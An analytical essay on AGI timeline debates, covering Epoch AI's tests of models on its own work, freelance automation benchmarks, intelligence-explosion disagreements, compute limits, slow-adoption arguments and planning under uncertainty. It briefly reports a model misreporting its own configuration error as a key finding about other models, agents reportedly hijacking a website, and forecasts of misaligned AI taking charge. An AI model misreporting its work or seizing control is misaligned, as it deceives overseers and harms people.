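### The objection that still stands: scores run ahead of usefulness

Epoch AI tested six AI models on its own work. For a first round in October 2026, its researchers chose 11 realistic tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account and received about as much context as a new employee would. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help. The researchers then graded the output against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work.

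Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is a failing score, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer-length limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one.

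A second round followed in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious handicap for a system meant to improve its work by reviewing it.

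Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have roughly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. An index can therefore measure general progress well but be a poor guide to which model will be more useful in a particular office, or how useful it will be. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than by what people do, choose tasks that are easy to grade, and can't always prevent companies from training models for the test.

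A model can meet 82% of the requirements and still fail every task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each of them 82% of the time, independently of the others. It will then meet all 20 less than 2% of the time. At 95% per requirement, the figure is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Real requirements aren't independent, but a system can probably still improve for a long time without being able to take over a task, and then become able to do so quite suddenly. Epoch has already seen this happen once, with a basic chart-making task. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch has partly automated that step.

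Freelance work shows a similar gap. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, that professionals had already completed for pay. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5%.

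Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, examined hundreds of the failures from 2025. The work fell short of a professional standard in 45.6% of them, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files, including cut-off videos and empty folders. Better agent software could presumably prevent empty folders fairly soon, but poor design is harder to fix because no program can reliably detect it.

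How far AI seems from doing real jobs depends heavily on the standard. An MIT study used text-based tasks from more than 10,000 entries in a US catalog of occupations, and people with experience of the work graded the results from 1 to 9. Fortune (2026) reports that in late 2025 AI reached a 7, meaning that the work was usable without edits, on roughly 65% of tasks. The chance of a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%. Another study, within a few months of this one, found AI as good as a professional on one project in forty. Its standard was higher than the MIT study's usable text, because AI had to produce complete projects, many of them visual, that matched paid work.

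The MIT results also complicate the argument about long projects. Success fell only slowly as tasks grew from a few minutes to several weeks of human work. Length may be less of an obstacle than the need for judgment, at least when the output is text.

People with short timelines can reply that the gap between scores and usefulness, though real, is closing. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports Remote Labor Index results from July 2026 of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The best agent's odds of success (successes per failure) had risen about sevenfold in nine months. If they kept rising at that rate, the best agent would match the professional on half of the projects by about February 2027 and on 90% by the end of that year. Low scores today therefore don't rule out high scores soon, although two data points can't support much of a forecast and the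 last projects may be the hardest.

Epoch's researchers don't treat their results as evidence for a long wait either. In an earlier essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho tried to automate his job there. AI failed all of the tasks, but Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Fable's average rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, which were less than a month apart, while Astra's did not change.

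Of this evidence, the results on research tasks count most against short timelines. Kokotajlo expects AI to acquire its missing abilities by automating AI research, but Epoch found that designing informative experiments and interpreting the results are among the things models do worst. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from a separate test, InnovationEval. Much more of the research at an AI company than at Epoch consists of code that a computer can check. Even so, someone who predicts full automation in 2027 has to expect this weakness to disappear within about a year.

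### Erdil and Kokotajlo on an intelligence explosion

For several years, Ege Erdil was one of the best-known defenders of long timelines. He worked at Epoch AI and co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, before joining Google DeepMind. His original argument was about the order in which AI acquires abilities. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that it was easier to make computers reason like adults than to make them perceive and move like one-year-olds. A common explanation is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and may be fairly simple. Erdil extended this to agency, the ability to pursue a goal in a messy environment, which animals have and even reasoning models seemed to lack. If he is right, AI's success at mathematics is weak evidence of how soon it will be able to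 run a project.

The part of Erdil's argument about physical skill applies to automating all work, not to AGI, which doesn't require it. Agency is necessary for both, and the evidence on it is mixed. The results on ARC-AGI-3 and Slay the Spire count against Erdil's argument, while the results on Epoch's open-ended tasks support it.

Erdil himself now expects rapid progress on these abilities. According to Patel, Erdil predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online game store, and control robots to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If both predictions come true, few people will still find the animal comparison a convincing reason to expect a long timeline.

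His dates have moved a long way too. In a discussion with his colleague Matthew Barnett for Epoch AI, he recalled a dialogue from November 2023 in which his timelines were about three times as long as Ajeya Cotra's, and hers about three times as long as Kokotajlo's. He and Barnett still differed by a factor of three. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, appeared on an episode of Patel's podcast that opened under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades". In November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. AGI and full automation aren't identical, but his expected wait shrank from about 30 years to 13 or 14 in about a year and a half. Over roughly the same period, the best time horizon on METR's tasks rose from about an hour to a reported working week, which is a good reason for anyone who expected agency to lag to reconsider.

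Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree about the "software-only singularity", an intelligence explosion that needs no additional hardware. In Erdil's description, a company has a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data from the outside world. Better AI systems find ways to use those resources more efficiently, which produces still better systems that find further improvements. If the loop continues through many factors of ten before it runs out, the company might make ten years of progress in six months.

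Erdil thinks the available evidence is too weak to make AGI likely in the next three years, and he gives it a 10–20% chance. Patel's summary puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% for AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo's figure is over 50%. Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on more than he had thought they would. Both considered the difference in probability fairly small and thought that society needs a realistic plan in either case.

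Comparing Kokotajlo's 2027 with Erdil's 2040 would exaggerate their disagreement, because the first date is for the automation of AI research and the second is for the automation of all work. The closest comparison is between their probabilities of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which are somewhat over 50% for Kokotajlo and 20% for Erdil. That difference matters a great deal to someone choosing between two bets, but much less to someone deciding whether to insure against an explosion.

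Although Erdil's median is 2040, his numbers imply that full automation is more likely in each of the next few years than in an average year of the 2030s. This assumes that an explosion would soon lead to full automation, and that full automation before 2030 is otherwise unlikely. His 15% chance over the next three years is then about 5% a year. Reaching 50% by the end of 2040 leaves 35% for the following 11 years, or about 3% a year.

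Nobody has yet been able to test whether the loop works without more hardware. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic favors Kokotajlo's view. But Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so its human and AI researchers could run far more experiments than before. The estimate therefore doesn't show how fast progress would be with a fixed stock of chips. The evidence would be convincing if a company's AI kept producing large efficiency gains while its hardware stayed roughly the same, but no leading company has had a reason to stop buying chips.

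### A slowdown around 2030

If software improvements alone can't sustain an intelligence explosion, how long computing power can keep growing matters much more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, compared with $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing about 4x a year, and OpenAI's about 3x.

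If Anthropic grew 4x a year, it would go from $40 billion to $1 trillion around the end of 2028 and to about $2.5 trillion, roughly 8% of the US economy, by the autumn of 2029. If Hastings-Woodhouse's trillion-dollar ceiling is about right, spending has to slow in about three years unless AI has made the economy much larger by then.

If growth in computing power slows, the later part of an AGI timeline becomes much longer. At 4x a year, computing power grows 25-fold in 2.3 years. Suppose growth then falls to 30% a year, which might be realistic if budgets stop rising and only the chips improve. The next 25-fold increase would take more than 12 years. AGI could arrive before 2029 if it needs less than the first 25-fold increase, but it would arrive around 2041 if it needs both and nothing else changes.

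The slowdown therefore mainly affects forecasts for the 2030s and gives little reason to doubt a date of 2027 or 2028. Kokotajlo can accept all of it and keep his median. Believers in short timelines also point out that progress has sources other than raw computing power. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, because its new measure also counts chips' memory and the connections between them. Algorithms improve too, and if AI takes over the work of finding better ones, they may improve faster just as hardware growth slows, though this depends on the loop that Erdil doubts.

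Data may run short as well. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that, on existing trends, AI companies would exhaust the stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning has eased this problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt an endless supply of new problems and a computer can check the answers. It helps less with work like Epoch's research design, where an expert has to judge each result, or with projects whose success becomes clear only after several months. Companies can pay experts to grade more work, and they could record how people carry out long projects, but both are slower and more expensive than collecting text from the internet. The shortage will matter much less if models learn to judge such work reliably themselves, but in Epoch's November test they still preferred their own work to better work by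 people.

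## The case for forecasting near-term deployment first

Early and late AGI dates both answer a question about what AI will be able to do. Some researchers think forecasters should start with how people will use the AI that already exists. Their argument goes like this:

1. Existing AI systems can already do a lot of work that people don't yet use them for.
2. Firms and workers take years to adopt a new capability.
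3. Changes to work over the next few years will therefore come mainly from the adoption of existing tools.
4. Employers, workers and governments can therefore plan for those years without agreeing on a date for AGI.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people work with AI, told Knowledge at Wharton at the end of 2025 that "we could stop with AI development today and have 10 years of disruption," because organizations have to rethink their processes before they can use AI well. He doesn't expect development to stop, though. When he made a similar estimate earlier, he called a world without further progress the least likely of his four scenarios, according to NAB Amplify.

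The weak version of the argument is that what AI can do and how people use it are separate questions that need separate forecasts. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 can accept this, since a hospital still has to decide what software to buy in 2027.

The strong version of this case is that AGI dates are a distraction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defended it in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and the bomb had immediate effects on the war. They expect that no level of capability will stand out as the obvious threshold for AGI, and that the economy will take decades to absorb the technology. In their view, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their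 plans if a company announced that it had built AGI.

The four steps above concern only the next few years. The strong version also requires new capabilities to keep spreading slowly after AI has matched skilled people at most cognitive work.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the full theory in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people can stay in control of it. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. They divide the transformation into stages, each with its own speed limits. Narayanan illustrated the stages with software engineering in a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, published by AI as Normal Technology.

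| Stage | Example from software engineering | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models get better at writing code | Computing costs, and researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | Companies build coding agents on top of the models | Reliability, and the need to learn from real use |
| Early adoption | Programmers try "vibe coding", then develop more careful ways of working with agents | The time people need to change their habits |
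| Adaptation | Firms might stop buying standard software and have it written for each team | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Narayanan thinks adaptation takes decades and has hardly started, even in software engineering.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a supplier of medical records software, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool partly inferred the disease from its treatment. Institutions that make decisions about individuals, such as judging how likely a defendant is to reoffend, tend to be cautious about new methods. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 such uses of prediction software and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

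Better methods don't necessarily remove this limit. The program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because companies could only expand their road tests gradually. Offices present a milder form of the problem, because much of what an AI system would need to know is in employees' heads and firms are reluctant to share the rest. Developers may therefore have to learn the same lessons separately in each industry or even each company.

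Narayanan and Kapoor also don't want governments to base policy on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. There are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever happens. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

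Most of these would help on any timeline. But they also favor making powerful AI widely available, and they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Whether that policy is wise depends partly on how likely such a system is, which is the kind of estimate they hoped not to need.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about self-improving AI. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was surprised that their original essay barely discussed it. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", possibly from AI that improves itself. He takes this possibility seriously but expects bottlenecks outside the laboratory to remain. For example, new medical treatments often need 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of patients. He also doubts that self-improvement is close, and their *At a glance*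 lists two case studies from August 2026 as early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

Two months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled, mostly because of AI, which makes that doubt harder to maintain. The estimate also matters for the strong version, because Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. So AGI dates are a distraction only for people who already think such a discontinuity is unlikely or far off.

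### What electrification required

The main historical evidence for slow adoption comes from the economist Paul David's study of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but factories took nearly 40 years to get the full productivity gains from electricity.

A steam-age factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. They gained little, because the machines still had to stand where the belts could reach them.

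Electricity's main advantage was that wires could carry power anywhere, so a factory could arrange its machines in the order the work flowed. But manufacturers first had to invent that layout and rebuild their plants. Workers in the new factories had more autonomy, so owners also had to change how they hired and trained people. Manufacturers learned all this by experiment, one industry at a time. Owners who put off electrification may have been reasonable to wait, because the early version wasn't worth much.

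Narayanan thinks people make the same mistake when they expect AI agents to be "drop-in replacements" for workers. Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim, and AI cuts the time to write the decision letter from 20 minutes to one. Customers will hardly notice if the file still waits a week for a supervisor's signature. To settle claims much faster, the insurer has to decide which ones need no signature and who pays when one of those goes wrong.

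Software engineering has a similar bottleneck. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of the job before AI. The rest is finding out what customers need, planning, testing, maintaining the software and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. If those parts take as long as before, even instant coding makes the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. But this limit lasts only until AI can help with the other two thirds, and an AGI would by definition be good at most of that work.

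The comparison with electricity has other weaknesses. A firm can try AI on the computers it already owns, whereas a factory owner had to pay for new machinery and often a new building. Electric motors also didn't become several times more capable each year after installation. Once an insurer has connected an AI model to its records and rewritten its rules, it can switch to a better model with much less effort. The first wave of AI at work could therefore be as slow as Narayanan expects, while the second could be much faster.

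### How much capability goes unused

Mollick and others call the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it a "capability overhang". One sign is how well models do on realistic tasks. OpenAI's GDPval test uses tasks from 44 occupations that took professionals an average of seven hours. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, reports that on 220 of these tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a professional's 83% of the time. Another sign is that users keep finding new abilities in systems they already have. Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement* describes how Claude Code users, including an Australian goatherd, worked out how to get it to produce finished programs without human help.

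Mollick blames much of the gap on interfaces. In One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces*, he writes that programmers have complete tools built around AI, while most other people type questions into a chatbot. He cites a small study of finance professionals who used GPT-4o to value a company. AI made them more productive, but they seemed to lose some of the gain because its sprawling answers overwhelmed them. The least experienced suffered most. GPT-4o is now obsolete, but in March 2026 Mollick doubted that newer models were much better in this respect.

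Narayanan suggests the less flattering explanation that people who try AI at work and give up may know something about its limits that AI companies don't. An average score, like METR's 50% success rate, doesn't show whether an agent always succeeds at the same tasks or fails unpredictably on all of them. In the first case, a firm could safely give the agent those tasks, but in the second, the agent would be nearly useless for automation. Narayanan and his colleagues measured consistency and other aspects of reliability in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

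Some of the unused capability is also too expensive to use. *‘Nobody knows anything’ and ‘this time is different’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Bank of America's estimate that AI could transform about 20% of workplace tasks, but that only 23% of those, or less than 5% of all tasks, were cost-effective to automate at current prices. After accounting for labor cost savings of about 27% per task and labor's share of total costs, about half, the bank put the maximum gain in labor productivity at 0.66%.

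The overhang is probably large in work that a person checks and corrects, and much smaller in work that a firm could hand over entirely. In Epoch AI's tests on its own work, no model met the employee standard on any task, which is also consistent with this.

How to forecast deployment depends on the cause of the overhang. A company can release a better interface at any time, and lower prices would make more tasks worth automating. But if firms are holding back because AI is unreliable, they are waiting for better models, and a deployment forecast has to include a capability forecast.

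### Whether AI has to spread slowly

In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that ChatGPT's growth in its first two months doesn't show that AI will spread much faster than electrical machinery did. Two months is long enough for curious people to try a chatbot but not to reorganize their work around it. Their original essay noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use amounted to 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

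Some of the guide's evidence is now out of date. The guide noted that ChatGPT had apparently grown to only 200 million users in the year after it reached 100 million. By the end of 2025, according to Mollick, a billion people were using generative AI every week.

The guide also gives an example of sudden adoption. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began to choose automatically when to reason, and this change increased use dramatically without requiring users to learn a new habit.

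Mollick argues that each new interface that closes part of the gap will feel like a leap in AI capability, even if the models stay the same. A large overhang could therefore lead to abrupt changes in whichever occupations get good tools first, while changes that need a new law or a new division of labor still take years.

AI might also help with its own deployment. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the normal-technology essay, suggests that a sufficiently flexible AI could adapt to a job as it is, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to redesign jobs. Agents can already do a little of this. Anthropic's Cowork can use a mouse and keyboard to operate programs that have no special connection for AI. When Mollick asked it to update a graph in a presentation and gave it a link to a newer paper, it downloaded the paper, found the graph and put it on the slide.

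Installing AI across a company is much harder, and AI companies still rely on people to do it. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and in May 2026 Mollick found it "weird" that AI companies were all building consulting arms. If their models were about to destroy all white-collar jobs, he asked, shouldn't those models also be able to help customers deploy them? This is good evidence that AI can't install itself as of 2026, but weak evidence about AGI, which could do most of the consultants' work. A person would still have to give AGI access to the firm's records and accept liability for its mistakes.

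Competition could also speed up deployment. A new firm has no old routines to redesign, and *Lab vs. Life* argues that a company that ignores the rules can outcompete those that follow them, citing Uber's disregard for taxi laws. But Uber later had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety, while the more careful Waymo became the leader. New firms can probably speed up deployment more easily in marketing or software than in medicine.

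### Planning without an AGI date

How much the AGI date matters to a plan depends on the lag between a capability and its use. If firms take three years to put a new AI capability to work, jobs at the end of 2029 will reflect the AI of late 2026, and a system that first exists in 2028 will change little before 2031. Someone planning for 2029 could then ignore the argument about AGI in 2028. If the lag is six months, they would have to consider everything released up to the middle of 2029. A software company should therefore probably pay more attention to capability forecasts than a hospital. Mollick told business leaders in May 2026 that "how good and how fast" AI becomes determines everything else, so his ten years of disruption don't commit him to the strong version.

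Deployment forecasts are also easier to check. For example, forecasters could predict what share of support requests a company's AI will resolve without human help in the last quarter of 2027. In early 2028, they could compare their predictions with the actual number and learn from the results. The company needs the number for its staffing budget anyway.

AGI forecasters may wait decades for such feedback, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will agree, even in hindsight, on whether AGI has arrived. A precise test would settle the question, but it may not measure anything that matters. The forecasting site Metaculus, for instance, defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040, but an employer could conclude little from that forecast about whether AI will replace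 physicists.

Forecasts about deployment can also be correct but uninformative if the question is badly chosen. In a survey by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but this included software that transcribes dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Someone who correctly predicted that most doctors would report using AI could still have been very wrong about how it was changing medicine.

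A forecasting question can be easy to check but hard to answer. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year forecast called *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor found its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but those about social effects mostly failed to get even the direction of change right, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. They concluded that technical progress is more predictable than its effects on society. This fits their preference for resilience, but it counts against the hope that deployment forecasts will be more accurate than AGI forecasts.

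Some plans need very little forecasting of either kind. Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, compares people who expect AI to replace much white-collar labor within about a decade with people who expect gradual change over several decades. He recommends steps that make sense in both cases, namely better data on AI and jobs, trials of practical training, and trials of wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when displaced workers take lower-paying jobs. A government can start all of these now, but it needs a forecast of job losses to know whether wage insurance will have to cover 200,000 people or 20 million. The higher figure is much more plausible if AI can soon do most cognitive work.

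## The case for keeping AGI timelines central

People who worry about losing control of advanced AI can accept most of the case for deployment forecasts and still want AGI timelines at the center of AI forecasting. They argue that AGI would have far larger effects than today's AI, that the necessary precautions take years, and that AGI may arrive before AI has put large numbers of people out of work for good. A government that underestimates job losses can expand wage insurance a year later, although people who lose work in the meantime will suffer. But if a company loses control of an AI system that outperforms people at nearly everything, the government may be unable to correct its mistake.

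### Modest odds and very large stakes

The philosopher Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, supports the stakes argument by pointing out that a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War (*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, interview with Rob Wiblin, 2026). Some AI safety researchers think the risk is much higher. Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

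A forecaster can believe that AGI probably won't arrive soon and still think that governments should prepare for it. Ord compares governments to the mayor of a town next to a volcano. If the volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't carry on as normal just because it probably won't erupt.

The harm might also be hard to reverse. People learned to manage cars and guns through weaker early versions and accidents that society could survive. Ord worries that if AI research sped up enough to fit five years of progress into one, society would skip the smaller failures that usually lead to regulation. Kokotajlo told Patel he expects that, without a substantial slowdown, misaligned AI systems (ones with goals their developers didn't intend) will probably be in charge in a couple of years, though he doesn't expect everyone to be dead by then.

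The problem with this reasoning is that it can justify almost any precaution if the disaster is big enough. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and it is easy to invent scenarios with odds like that. Defenders can reply that nobody in this debate is talking about odds that small. Even Erdil, who has relatively long timelines, gives an intelligence explosion a 10–20% chance within three years.

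That reply is sound but incomplete, because the value of a precaution also depends on how likely AGI is to go badly and how likely the precaution is to prevent that. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving soon and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, and the precaution has a 1% chance of preventing this. The precaution would then save 800,000 lives in expectation. But the 1% is a guess that nobody can check, and the precaution might also do harm. Ord, who favors a moratorium on superintelligence, admits that it could provoke a backlash or leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when the moratorium ends. A 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that wouldn't otherwise have happened could cancel the benefit. The stakes are a strong reason to take AGI seriously, but they don't show that any particular plan is worth backing.

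### Precautions that take years

The mayor also has to decide what to prepare. If the volcano may erupt within a year, there is no time to build earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. If the town has ten years, earthworks could save the buildings too, but only if work starts long before the eruption. The mayor can't wait for the experts to agree on a date. Ord thinks the same is true of AI, because he expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, when only crude responses will be possible.

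Safety research is one of the precautions that take a long time. Kokotajlo (2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) told a Senate subcommittee that the science of aligning AI agents is "very new and underdeveloped" and more like psychology than engineering.

Lawmaking is also slow. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). News broke the same week that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website. The Senate was on summer recess, and Irwin (2026) found in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that politicians were busy with things other than passing AI bills.

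International agreements usually take longer still. The US Treasury Secretary said in October that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system with China, according to Stan (2026) in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a far more ambitious treaty that would halt dangerous AI advances while preserving access to current, safe applications.

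A treaty like that needs a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Ord gives an example from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers. Someone eventually suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people come up with such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time, and that many who call AI verification impossible have thought about it for less than a day. He suggests that countries could destroy matching numbers of AI chips, or use chips that report their location.

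### A precaution that takes four years

A hypothetical example shows when the odds of AGI matter to a decision. At the end of 2026, a government is considering an inspection system for AI data centers that will take four years to prepare. If it starts immediately, the system will be ready at the end of 2030. If it waits a year to learn more, it will avoid some mistakes and save $1 billion, but the system won't be ready until the end of 2031. Waiting therefore does harm only if AGI arrives during 2031.

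One adviser gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years, and another gives it 40%. Both spread that chance evenly over the five years, so the first gives 2031 a 2% chance and the second gives it 8%. The expected loss from waiting is the chance for that year multiplied by the damage the system would prevent.

| Damage prevented if the system is ready | Expected loss from waiting, 10% adviser | Expected loss from waiting, 40% adviser | Better decision |
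|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | Wait, on either estimate |
| $30 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.4 billion | Wait at 10%, start now at 40% |
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $40 billion | Start now, on either estimate |

The advisers' disagreement changes the decision only if the system would prevent between $12.5 billion and $50 billion of damage. Someone who thinks the system has even a small chance of preventing a global catastrophe would put the figure far above $50 billion, and so would start now whichever adviser's estimate they used.

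The odds can matter more when the government has to choose between precautions. Suppose it can afford the four-year system or a simpler one, but not both, and the simpler one would be ready in a year but prevent only 80% as much damage. Assume also that AGI will arrive eventually and that either system would still be useful when it does. The first adviser gives the four-year system a 92% chance of being ready in time and the simpler one a 98% chance. Since 80% of 98% is about 78%, this adviser prefers the four-year system. The second adviser puts the chances at 68% and 92%. Since 80% of 92% is about 74%, this adviser prefers the simpler system. If the simpler system prevented only half as much damage as the four-year one, both advisers would choose the four-year system.

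### Whether mass unemployment would come first

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that mass job losses will come before AGI. A government that plans to deal with unemployment first and AGI later may therefore not get the warning it expects. His argument, in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, starts from how capable AI would have to be to cause lasting mass unemployment.

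If AI replaced the more than 3 million truck drivers in America, Karnofsky expects they would find other jobs, as workers have throughout centuries of automation. To keep them out of work permanently, AI would have to beat them at essentially every task anyone would pay for, including caring for people who want human company, doing intricate work by hand, and interviewing neighbors. AI that could do everything even 10% of people can do might need human-level language, logic, movement and social skills. Karnofsky finds it odd to suppose that such AI would take decades more to match scientists and engineers.

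AI that can transform the world might come before AI that can do all low-skilled work. Karnofsky calls AI that can automate scientific and technological progress PASTA. It might not need to match people at certain kinds of movement or social interaction, so it could cause an explosion in productivity, or human extinction, while caregivers still had jobs. He suspects that people expect low-skilled work to be automated first because they assume that what is easy for people will be easy for AI. The record so far supports him, since AI could solve research-level mathematics problems before it could fold laundry at human speed.

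Ord suggests another reason why unemployment might come late. A new superintelligent system might be like a brilliant graduate, with great ability but no experience, relationships or knowledge of how a particular company works. He guesses that the system could take between six months and 20 years to become good at senior jobs, depending on the job. Employment figures could therefore look fairly normal for some time after a company had built a system much more intelligent than its staff.

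Not everyone accepts this order. In the LessWrong discussion of Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, one commenter found it plausible that robots and better language models could leave half of all people permanently unemployable years before AI could take over from humanity. Another replied that AI systems in such a world would also be doing AI research, perhaps making conceptual work on algorithms more than 100 times faster, and that much more capable systems would therefore soon follow. The first commenter became less certain. But the reply depends on automated research leading quickly to much better AI, which Erdil doubts.

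Karnofsky's argument is only about lasting unemployment, not temporary job losses, so it doesn't apply to a call center worker who needs a year to find a new job. Although it is no reason to stop forecasting how AI will change work in the next few years, it is a good reason not to rely on mass unemployment as an early warning of AGI.

### Toby Ord's "Broad Timelines"

Preparing for AGI requires some idea of when it might come, and experts disagree widely. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord argues that people should adopt a wide probability distribution instead of trying to decide which expert is right. He forecasts "transformative AI", a higher threshold than AGI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

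His first reason is that experts disagree. Someone with a narrow timeline has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree with them are very unlikely to see things more clearly than they do, although such people do so about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

Ord thinks it is reasonable to simply combine the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. Their medians for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years away, according to *AI Timelines*. Combining the forecasts means averaging the probabilities for each date. If three forecasters put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60%, 25% and 5%, the average is 30%. Giving the most skeptical forecaster twice the weight of each of the others lowers it to about 24%, which is still too high to ignore.

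Ord's second reason is that the experts' distributions are wide. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but he gave top-expert AI only a 27% chance of arriving by 2028, its most likely year, in the forecast Ord examined. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also divided the forecast by presidential term, with a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. By Kokotajlo's estimate, a plan designed only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of being wrong.

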